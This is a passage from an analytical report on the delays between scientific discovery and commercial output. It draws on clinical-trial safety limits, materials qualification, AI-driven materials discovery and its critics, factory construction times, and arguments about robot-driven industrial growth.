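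If none of the n people in a trial has a particular side effect, statisticians estimate that the true risk could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For drugs that people take long term for conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidelines suggest testing about 1,500 people, including at least 100 for a year. Testing 1,500 people could still miss a side effect that affects one in 500. Because 100 people must take the drug for a year, it can't get from first human dose to approval in much less than a year, however well it works.

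Even very large trials miss some harms. About 20,000 people received Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in its main trial. In April 2021, when more than 6.8 million doses had been given, US authorities paused its use after six cases of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. The harm from Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, took longer to detect. The FDA approved the drug in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Merck said the difference became apparent after 18 months of treatment.

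Better models might warn of some of a drug's dangers, but animal tests have missed even immediate ones. Hwang recalls a 2006 trial in which six healthy volunteers had a catastrophic inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of a single dose. Treatments that permanently alter a patient's cells also pose long-term risks because patients can't stop taking them. The FDA recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for gene therapies that insert DNA into the genome.

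Regulators can approve a drug before long-term safety follow-up ends, so the lag from discovery to first sale can shrink even when the follow-up takes as long as before. Early patients then bear more of the risk, and some of the economic gain may be temporary if the drug is later withdrawn, as happened when Merck withdrew rofecoxib after five years on sale.

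## From laboratory sample to qualified material

Most new materials don't need a regulator's approval before sale, yet they take about as long as drugs to reach the market. The American Physical Society (APS) says this usually takes 10 to 20 years, and the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) gives the same range from laboratory discovery to commercial product. In 2011 the United States launched the Materials Genome Initiative to at least halve this time, and China later set a similar goal. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (詹, 2026) quotes Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, as saying that researchers worldwide have generally not met this goal.

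### The stages and what fails at each

| Stage | What the developer must show | Common reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted structure | The compound should be stable, according to a calculation | The calculation leaves out heat and disorder |
| Synthesis | Someone can make it | The ingredients react too slowly or form something else |
| Measured properties | A real sample performs as hoped | Impurities spoil it, or a good property comes with a bad one |
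| Reproducible process | Every batch comes out the same | The result depends on humidity or one person's skill |
| Pilot plant | The process works with kilograms or tonnes | Heating and mixing become uneven, or costs stay too high |
| Qualification | The material passes a customer's or regulator's tests | It degrades, or its weakest samples are too weak |
| Supply chain | Suppliers can deliver it for years | An ingredient is scarce, or only one firm makes it |

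Some of the trouble in the pilot plant comes from geometry. A tank ten times as wide as a flask of the same shape holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the wall area, so each litre has a tenth as much wall through which to lose heat. A reaction that stays at an even temperature in the flask may therefore overheat in the middle of the tank.

Rare defects also matter more in products with many parts. If one battery cell in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw, a laboratory that builds 50 cells will probably never see it. A car with 4,000 cells has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one flawed cell. To bring that chance below 1 percent, the manufacturer must reduce flaws to about one cell in 400,000.

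Customers want to test material made by the process that will supply them, because a different furnace or ingredient can change how the material behaves. Qualification therefore has to wait for at least a pilot line, and the supplier may have to repeat some of the tests if the process later changes.

### Cost, purity and durability

Announcements of new materials usually report one impressive number, such as a solar cell's efficiency. Buyers care more about what the material costs over its life. Suppose a new solar panel costs as much to buy and install as an ordinary one and produces 20 percent more electricity, but lasts 10 years instead of 25. Over its life it produces less than half as much electricity, so each unit costs about twice as much. The new panel would have to last nearly 21 years to match the ordinary one, or 17.5 years if investors discount future income by 6 percent a year.

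An electrolyte is the part of a battery that carries ions between the electrodes. In 2011, Japanese researchers reported a solid electrolyte that conducted lithium ions about as well as the liquids in ordinary batteries. But it contained germanium, which is expensive, and it reacted with moist air and with lithium metal. Conductivity is also a poor guide to how a whole battery will perform. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a robotic search for better-conducting electrolytes, after which researchers had to run tests in complete cells.

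Impurities can cause problems long after a product has succeeded. In 2006, when Sony had been selling lithium-ion batteries for 15 years, Dell recalled 4.1 million laptop batteries with Sony cells because tiny metal particles left over from manufacturing could cause short circuits.

### Lithium-ion batteries and perovskite solar cells

| | Lithium-ion batteries | Perovskite solar cells |
|---|---|---|
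| First published cell | 1976 | 2009 |
| First commercial sale | 1991 | 2022 |
| Years between them | 15 | 13 |
| Mass sale | 1990s in electronics, 2010s in cars | Not by the end of 2025 |

In 1976, Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at Exxon, published a forerunner of today's lithium-ion batteries. One of its electrodes was lithium metal, which can grow needles that cause short circuits when the battery recharges. In 1980, John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a better material for the other electrode, lithium cobalt oxide. Akira Yoshino of the Japanese company Asahi Kasei then replaced the lithium metal with carbon and had a prototype by 1985. Other companies kept trying to make lithium metal work. One of them, Moli Energy in Canada, had to recall its phone batteries in 1989 after some caught fire.

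Carbon stores only about a tenth as much charge per gram as lithium metal, but manufacturers chose it because it was safe enough to sell and survived hundreds of charges. Sony, which sold the first lithium-ion batteries, could also coat the electrodes with methods it already used for magnetic tape. Battery prices fell by about 97 percent over the next 25 years, which made electric cars affordable.

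Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light well and are cheap to make from solution. The first perovskite solar cell turned 3.8 percent of sunlight into electricity and failed within minutes, because its liquid electrolyte dissolved the crystals. In 2012, researchers made solid-state cells with efficiencies near 10 percent. By 2025, small cells that combined perovskite with silicon had reached almost 35 percent, well above the best cells made from silicon alone.

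The Chinese company Microquanta shipped thousands of perovskite panels without silicon for a commercial solar project in 2022. Oxford PV, a British company, shipped the first commercial panels that combined perovskite with silicon in September 2024. They were 24.5 percent efficient, compared with about 34 percent for the best laboratory cells at the time. It is hard to coat a whole panel as evenly as a cell the size of a fingernail. Moisture, heat and light also degrade perovskites, and buyers expect a solar panel to last 25 years.

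### Why a 25-year claim needs extrapolation

Manufacturers can't wait 25 years to sell a panel, so they age it artificially. In a standard test, a panel spends 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 85°C and 85 percent humidity. Heat speeds up most chemical reactions, and a formula known as the Arrhenius equation estimates by how much:

acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins. E, the activation energy, measures how strongly the reaction responds to temperature, and k is a physical constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin). For a panel that normally runs at 45°C, the effect of heat alone is:

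| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Acceleration at 85°C | Years of use that 1,000 hours represent | Years of testing needed to represent 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 times | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 17 times | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 39 times | 4.5 | 0.6 |

The number of years of use that a test simulates depends heavily on the activation energy, which engineers have to estimate from tests at several temperatures. A company that assumed 0.9 electronvolts and tested its panels for seven or eight months would believe it had simulated 25 years of use, but if the true value were 0.5, it would have simulated about five years.

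The formula also works only if the panel fails the same way when hot as in normal use. One widely studied perovskite changes its crystal structure at around 55°C, so a test at 85°C ages a different structure from the one on a cool roof. Real panels also go through day and night, frost and rain. Some light damage to perovskites heals in the dark, so tests under constant light can be misleading.

Outdoor tests avoid these problems, but they're slow. A panel that loses a fifth of its output over 25 years loses about 0.8 percent a year. One that ages twice as fast loses 1.6 percent, and the usual error in measuring a panel's power is large enough to hide the difference after one year. Engineers can check their extrapolations for silicon panels against decades of outdoor records. Perovskites have no such records, and more computing can't produce a 25-year record for a product first sold in 2022.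 A manufacturer can still sell earlier by offering a warranty, if buyers and banks trust the company to honor it.

Machine learning can shorten ageing tests when a product resembles others already tested to failure. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites work by Attia, whose team predicted battery lifetimes from the first charging cycles. The team used these predictions to compare 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days, while testing every method to failure would have taken more than 500 days. But the model had learned from similar cells, and a new chemistry might fail in a way that does not appear in its data.

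### A steel that computers helped to qualify

The American company QuesTek designs alloys using models that link a metal's composition and heat treatment to its internal structure and strength. Its corrosion-resistant landing-gear steel, Ferrium S53, first flew on a US Air Force jet in December 2010, roughly a decade after design began. Its next aircraft steel, Ferrium M54, went from the start of design to use in the hooks that stop Navy jets on aircraft carriers in about seven years. That is about three years less than S53 took, and at least three years less than the usual 10 to 20 years.

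Part of the saving came in qualification. Aircraft designers need to be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of the metal will exceed a given strength. If engineers use the weakest of n test pieces to set that strength, they need 299 pieces, because the chance that all n came from the stronger 99 percent is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent when n is 299. More refined statistical methods need only about 100 pieces, but these must come from around ten production batches, and few steelmakers want to make ten batches of a steel that nobody is buying yet.

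QuesTek modelled how small variations in composition and processing would affect strength, and combined the results with measurements from the first few batches. This gave designers a forecast of the minimum strength years before testing was complete. Engineers still tested the remaining batches, but customers could start planning parts sooner.

Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University expects AI to save more time. He told 詹 that an alloy that once took 20 years to develop may now take six months to three years. That is plausible for finding a composition and making good samples, but a safety-critical part would also need production batches, fatigue tests and corrosion tests.

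### GNoME and its critics

GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for proposing crystals, works at the first stage. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how it generates more than a billion candidates by swapping some of the elements in known crystals. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy and passes the most promising to a slower physics calculation, whose results help train the network for the next round. A compound counts as stable if it has less energy than any mixture of competing compounds, because it then does not tend to break down into them.

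GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with those in earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable. By the last round, physics calculations confirmed more than 80 percent of the network's choices. That figure measures agreement between two computer methods, not success in a laboratory. However, experimenters had independently made crystals that matched 736 of the stable structures.

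Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" that GNoME's predictions included compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They picked ten of the predicted compounds at random and matched every one to a structure type that chemists already knew. About 42,000 of the predicted compounds, or 11 percent, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which rules out most uses. They add that chemists normally call a compound a material only once it has shown some use, while GNoME's predictions mostly concern stability.

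Their main technical objection is about disorder. The physics calculation describes crystals at absolute zero, where similar atoms can sit in a strict pattern. In a furnace, those atoms tend to mix at random, and the result is often a variant of a known compound. Mixing two elements evenly lowers the free energy, which determines what forms, by kT × ln 2 per mixed atom, or about 0.076 electronvolts at 1,000°C. The predicted pattern forms only if it lowers the energy by more than that, and for elements as similar as terbium and samarium it probably doesn't.

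### From predicted crystals to real ones

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tries to make predicted compounds. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes suggest ingredients and temperatures, and robots mix the powders, heat them and take X-ray measurements. If less than half the product is the intended compound, another algorithm proposes a new recipe. A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human, according to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023).

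*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, since corrected to 36 from 57. Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes worked, and many samples contained prominent by-products. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 outright failures. Researchers made two of the failed targets by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures, steps the robots could not yet initiate on their own.

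Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They judged two-thirds of the claimed successes to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Robert Palgrave, a co-author, had already published a critical analysis on X in 2023. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, responded that December with extra data that he argued confirmed the results, according to Chemistry World. He accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

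In their January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues stated that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. The two groups still count successes differently because A-Lab's team includes partly disordered versions of the target compound. A-Lab's results are good evidence that robots can make many compounds quickly, but not that they can find new ones.

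In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues published a stricter test in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and counted a success only if the predicted structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They also reviewed earlier tests, including *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025), in which the team used a model to choose targets that looked easy to make and finished their experiments in three days.

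| Predictions tested | Targets | Made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, corrected count | 57 | 36 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 3 |

The best result came from a family of compounds in which chemists already had a good sense of what would be stable, so high success rates may not carry over to unfamiliar chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues also obtained a fourth compound with a previously unknown structure, but it differed from the predicted one. The team was testing predictions, not looking for products, but its three clear successes are between 63 and 93 percent platinum by weight, so few manufacturers could afford to use them in bulk.

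### Automated laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Newer laboratories measure useful properties as well as making powders. Berkeley's team has built a version of A-Lab inside a sealed glovebox for compounds that air would destroy. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes its first campaign, on lithium compounds that might serve as solid battery electrolytes. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* reviews a German robot that varied ten manufacturing settings for perovskite solar cells and produced cells with efficiencies above 23 percent. Unlike a list of crystals, this kind of work could shorten the search for a reproducible process.

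In June 2026, Aalto University announced two new superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. A team led from Finland screened candidates with machine learning and quantum calculations, and researchers at Rice University in Texas then made both materials and confirmed that they superconduct. *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料，为寻找室温超导体提供新路径* (张, 2026) reports that theory had predicted only about 20 of the more than 7,000 previously known superconductors. Predicting two more is therefore an advance, although neither material is close to becoming a product.

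Language models can now search for materials too, but with similar limits. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* asked seven models to find insulators that conduct heat well enough to cool stacked computer chips. All seven found candidates that passed the computer checks, but only one candidate had a plausible route to synthesis.

詹 reports that the physicist Konstantin Novoselov, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on graphene, said in 2026 that he had seen no major breakthrough from five or six years of AI materials discovery. In the same article, the chemist Jürgen Caro points out that researchers already have more than 100,000 metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals that can capture gases. He argues that researchers need to keep the existing ones working in the presence of water and impurities rather than find another 100,000.

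Investors are betting that better laboratories will change this. Periodic Labs, co-founded by one of GNoME's developers, raised $300 million in its first funding round, according to Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery*. If such companies succeed, they could cut discovery "from decades to a few years or less", according to the journalist David Rotman, quoted by MIT News. The first sales may well come from improved versions of known materials, because AI predicts best for materials similar to those in its training data, and these already have suppliers and test methods. According to the forum post *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, no new material was known to have emerged from GNoME's own crystals.

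### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, economists seemed to have direct evidence that AI was speeding up the whole path from discovery to product. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. He claimed that teams with the tool produced 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot*. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

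MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) withdrew the university's support for the paper after an internal review. MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Privacy rules kept it from publishing the details. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. The Atlantic reports that the online archive that hosted the paper has since removed it.

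Nobody can vouch for the paper's data, so it is not evidence for any effect of AI on research, and any forecast that took its numbers from the paper has the same problem. The paper also claimed that gains shrank between the laboratory and the product, as one would expect if testing and manufacturing were the bottleneck, but it is not evidence for that pattern either.

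## Building factories and bringing them to full output

Once a drug is approved or a material passes qualification, a company must make it in quantity. If no existing plant can do that, the company has to build one. A large factory usually takes two to five years to go from the decision to invest to its first output, a period called the time to build. The ramp-up to planned volume and quality often takes another year or two.

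Kydland and Prescott (1982) brought construction time into standard models of the economy in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*. Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, explain that each investment project in the model takes four quarters, with spending spread evenly across them. Cutting the construction time to one quarter barely changed the model's booms and recessions. Planning has a larger effect, they argue, because a company can't spend heavily on a project until it has drawings, financing and permits. They cite a 1960 survey by Mayer in which major industrial projects took 22 months on average, including seven months before construction.

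In the IMF paper *The Facts About Time-to-Build* (2000), Petya Koeva Brooks used newspaper and trade-journal reports to measure how long new plants took to build. Construction took around two years in most industries, and varied little with the size of the project or the state of the economy.

The range is much wider in India. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) examined large projects there, from steel plants to irrigation canals. Half took 2.5 years or less, but one in ten took at least ten years. A project that cost ten times as much as another took about 50 percent longer. Companies also had some choice about speed. When Indian banks cut lending, the companies most affected started fewer projects but finished existing ones sooner, apparently because they wanted the income earlier. Building faster can be expensive. The US government rushed to finish the Pentagon during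 the Second World War, and it cost $63 million instead of the planned $35 million.

### From the decision to full output

These are rough ranges for large plants in rich countries:

| Step | Typical length | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Site choice and design | 6–12 months | Land, water, financing |
| Permits | 6–18 months, or several years with a full federal review | Overlapping local, state and national rules |
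| Power connection | 1–7 years | Grid studies, new lines, scarce transformers |
| Construction | 1–2.5 years | Shortages of skilled workers |
| Equipment, from order to installation | 1–3 years | Few suppliers, few trained installers |
| Qualification | 6–18 months | Failed batches, inspections |
| Ramp-up | 1–3 years | Low yields, inexperienced staff |

Companies overlap these steps where they can, so the total time is much less than the sum of the steps. Suppose permits take one year, construction takes two, and the company applies for a power connection on the first day. If the connection takes three years, power arrives just as the builders finish. If it takes five, the finished plant stands idle for two years.

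How long permitting takes depends heavily on which rules apply. US air-quality permits can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Full environmental reviews under federal law averaged 4.5 years, but a private factory needs one only if the government's involvement is large enough. The prospect of subsidies made such reviews more likely for chip plants, and in October 2024 Congress exempted many of the subsidised projects.

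### A chip plant in Arizona

In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, announced a $12 billion plant in Phoenix. By 2026 its plans there had grown to $265 billion and a dozen facilities. The first two plants have followed this schedule:

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | April 2021 | By December 2022 |
| First equipment arrives | December 2022 | Late 2026 (planned) |
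| Production target as of December 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | Second half of 2027 (planned) |
| Years from start of construction | About 3.5 | About 5 |

The 2022 targets come from TSMC (2022). In July 2023 the company postponed the first plant's production to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people trained to install the equipment, according to KTAR News' *TSMC delays start of Phoenix chip factory production, citing skilled worker shortage* (2023). It sent technicians from Taiwan, and the plant reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024. By October 2024, the plant's yield, the share of its chips that work, was already higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024).

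A chip plant's building can be finished long before the plant produces chips. TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona plant in 2025, but Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment would not start moving in until the fourth quarter of 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains that engineers must then get the line to make usable chips consistently, and customers must qualify their own designs on it. Some of the delay may be deliberate. The building accounts for only 20 to 40 percent of a new chip plant's cost, so a company can put it up early and wait for firmer demand before buying the machines.

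The chips also need packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one part. TSMC did not begin early work on its first Arizona packaging plant until 2026.

VerWey compared 635 chip plants built worldwide from 1990 to 2020. They took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the Americas. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about 1,300 days.

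TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2025 that the company's US plant had taken at least twice as long as one in Taiwan because every step required a permit (South China Morning Post, *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*, 2025). The construction company Exyte has found a similar ratio. It puts the time from permits and design to first production at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, compared with about 20 for one very large plant in Taiwan (Semiconductor Digest).

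Permits only partly explain slow fab construction in the US. VerWey's figures exclude permits obtained before construction began, yet the US average still rose by 38 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that American crews do not build around the clock. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz mainly credits experience, saying that Taiwanese builders do this work so often that their drawings can omit half the detail in Western ones. The US president of one Taiwanese builder told Nikkei Asia (*Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*) that the company had underestimated both the permit waits and the detail required in blueprints in Arizona.

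AI could help with several of these problems. Blaschitz recommends testing a detailed computer model of the plant during design, so that engineers find faults before construction starts. Software could also prepare permit applications and train installers. AI can't do much about the water supply in the Arizona desert or visas for Taiwanese engineers, two of the constraints in TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026).

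### The GLP-1 shortages

Semaglutide and tirzepatide are injected drugs for diabetes and obesity that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite and blood sugar. Regulators had approved both drugs and patients wanted them, but for two to three years the manufacturers could not supply enough.

| | Semaglutide (Novo Nordisk) | Tirzepatide (Eli Lilly) |
|---|---|---|
| US approval for diabetes | December 2017 | May 2022 |
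| US approval for weight loss | June 2021 | November 2023 |
| FDA lists a shortage | March 2022 | December 2022 |
| FDA declares the shortage over | February 2025 | December 2024 |

Sterile filling was one of the main bottlenecks. Wegovy, the weight-loss version of semaglutide, launched in June 2021. Six months later, a contractor that filled its syringes stopped work because of quality problems. Novo Nordisk then struggled to supply new patients, and in 2023 it restricted starter doses in the United States so that existing patients could continue treatment.

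Wegovy sales kept growing throughout the shortage, from about 6 billion Danish kroner in 2022 to 58 billion in 2024. Limited capacity spread the drug's contribution to output over several years.

The companies responded with some of the largest investments in the industry's history, but most of the new capacity came too late to end the shortages. Lilly announced a manufacturing site in Lebanon, Indiana, in May 2022 and broke ground in April 2023. In May 2024 it raised the planned investment to $9 billion, largely to make tirzepatide's active ingredient. It expected to start production in late 2026 and expand output through 2028. That is about four and a half years from announcement to first production and six or more to full output. The shortage ended two years before the planned start, thanks to plants that Lilly and its contractors already had or had begun earlier, including one in North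 Carolina that Lilly announced in 2020.

Novo Nordisk committed $4.1 billion in June 2024 to another filling plant in North Carolina, due for completion between 2027 and 2029. It also took over three working plants from the contractor Catalent for $11 billion. It expected even these plants to add capacity only gradually from 2026, about two years after it announced the deal.

Drug plants take a long time partly because a company must show that each line reliably makes the same product. It typically makes several full-scale batches in a row, tests them, and monitors samples for degradation. The FDA aims to decide within four months on a request to make an approved drug at a new site, so its review is a small part of the wait.

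Lilly prepared differently for orforglipron, a weight-loss pill that needs no injection pens. By the end of 2024, before the final trials had finished, the company held about $550 million of pre-launch inventory, mostly orforglipron. Lilly took the same kind of financial risk as the makers of the COVID-19 vaccines.

### Data centres as the fast case

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 Nvidia AI chips at a site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It doubled the number in another 92 days. An ordinary large data centre takes about one and a half to three years to build.

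xAI saved time on almost every step in the earlier table. It moved into a former appliance factory, so it didn't need to construct a building. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and added batteries. The chips, racks and cooling equipment were already in production elsewhere. xAI also didn't have to qualify a product, because a failed cluster can be repaired without recalling anything from customers.

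Some of the speed came from using turbines whose pollution affected other people. Residents and environmental groups objected, and the county granted a permit for 15 of the turbines only in July 2025, about a year after the first began running.

A data centre is also quick to build because the work is mostly assembling equipment made in other factories. The 122 days exclude the years it took to build the plants that made the chips. Assembly goes quickly while suppliers have spare capacity, but by 2025 many had none. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, took two to four years to arrive. At the end of 2025, the manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of gas turbines and was expanding its output towards 20 gigawatts a year, so new customers faced a wait of roughly four years. In northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market,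 the utility Dominion has warned that the biggest projects could wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

Chips are scarce too. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that data-centre demand has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. They expect prices to keep rising for a time as demand exceeds production capacity.

Developers have avoided some of these delays, for example by generating power on site or agreeing to use less when the grid is under strain. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their use for the equivalent of 0.25 percent of the year, or about 22 hours. Data centres could then open sooner and with fewer new power stations, though some places would still need new lines and transformers.

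### Discoveries that need no new plant

Some discoveries, especially in software, can raise output as soon as people start using them, because they run on existing equipment. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves algorithms, had found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres. The new method recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

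Better control can also raise a factory's output. If engineers raise the yield of a chip line from 60 to 80 percent, the same machines make a third more working chips. Regulators can still slow such improvements, but rules can be written to allow them. VerWey describes a flexible air permit that let Intel make 150 to 200 changes at a plant in Oregon without separate approvals, as long as total emissions stayed below an agreed limit. This saved the company hundreds of business days.

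New products can also be made on existing production lines if they are similar enough to what those lines already make. On 30 June 2022, the FDA advised COVID-19 vaccine makers to add a component against newer variants, and it authorised the updated boosters on 31 August. Makers needed to change the vaccine's genetic sequence, but not how they produced it or filled the vials. Battery companies can likewise make sodium-ion cells on much the same equipment as lithium-ion cells.

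AI could make it more common to develop new products that existing factories can produce. A research team can tell its software to search only for materials that suit existing furnaces and coating machines, or for drugs that ordinary tablet presses can handle. But the team may then miss a better product that needs a new process.

Spare capacity limits the gains from making new products on existing production lines. US factories run at a little over three-quarters of capacity on average, so in theory they could make up to about 30 percent more, but the idle lines may be in the wrong industries. If a line is already full, a new product displaces an existing one, and the economy gains only the difference in value between the two.

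### The case for an industrial explosion

The argument so far assumes that people build factories at roughly the speed they do now. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI and robots could change this through a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories. They work at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, and describe their paper as a rough research note.

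Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise physical output even before robots can do most manual work. AI could direct workers through cameras and earphones, plan production and coordinate large projects. They estimate that more productive workers would multiply output by about two, better-run firms by three, and office workers moving to manual jobs by two, or roughly ten times in all. This seems too high for industries where machines limit output. Chip plants already run day and night, so better-directed workers could raise output only by improving yields or getting more from each machine.

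The next stage begins when robots can do all the physical work of making more robots, including the mining, machining and construction. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the stock would then take to double in two ways:

- **Output compared with capital.** US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment. If they made nothing but new plant and equipment, they could double their stock in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.
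- **Payback time.** A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked day and night as well as a very productive person, its work would be worth about $240,000 a year and it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly raises this to one or two years, and cheaper AI planning brings it back to about one.

The paper's final estimate is about a year in the main text but "a few years" in an appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took six years.

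Doubling times should then shrink as manufacturers gain experience and costs fall. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. With a constant doubling time of one year, the stock would grow a thousandfold in ten years. If the growth rate instead doubled after every three doublings, the same growth would take 5.4 years, or 16 years if the first doubling took three years rather than one. Much of the disagreement about the next decade is therefore about how long the first doubling would take, and there is little evidence on that.

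They think capacity could eventually double in days or weeks. They base this limit on animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

### Permits, minerals, machine tools and cautious investors

A factory under construction produces nothing, and this matters more as growth speeds up. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that complex plants often take more than a year to build, but treat this as a small factor. Suppose that each dollar of working capital produces *a* dollars of new capital a year, and that new capital takes L years to build. The growth rate g then satisfies:

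g = a × e^(−gL)

The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g. If nothing wears out, it comes to this many years:

| New capital per dollar of working capital each year | No time to build | One year to build | Two years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| $1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| $4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If plants took two years to build, making them eight times as productive would cut the doubling time only from 2.4 years to 0.9. Even 0.9 years would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but doubling times of weeks would require builders to finish factories and their power supplies in weeks.

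Permits could keep construction slow even if robots did the work. The likely reply is that governments can waive rules when they want something badly enough, as Congress did for chip plants, and that an industrial explosion needs only one country willing to allow it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage here.

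Minerals are a harder problem in the short run. VerWey cites a White House report that gives ten years as a reasonable minimum for developing a mineral project, not counting permits. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people find substitutes, use materials more efficiently and improve mining. They add that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Their argument works well against the claim that growth must stop, but less well against the claim that it will be slow for a decade, since today's robots need copper and rare-earth magnets, and substitutes need testing too. Robots might open mines much faster than people do, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

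The machines that make other machines may be scarcer still. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. Davidson and Hadshar accept that if one type of equipment improves slowly and has no good substitute, it could hold back everything else. AI could help more firms learn to make such machines, because much of the difficulty lies in know-how, but those firms would still have to build prototypes, measure their errors and try again.

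Some companies are also wary of investing in new factories. Turbine makers have been slow to expand because a boom in US gas power collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with too much capacity. Investors can move very quickly when they expect high returns, as they have with data centres, so the caution may be strongest among suppliers further up the chain, who bear the risk if demand disappears.

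Falling prices are another reason to wait. Davidson and Hadshar cite an estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40 percent a year. At that rate, a company would save $40,000 by waiting a year to buy a $100,000 robot. That is worthwhile if the robot would do only $30,000 of work in that year, but not if it would do $240,000. Investors are therefore likely to stay cautious until robots work well in ordinary factories.

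## How new products and methods spread through the economy

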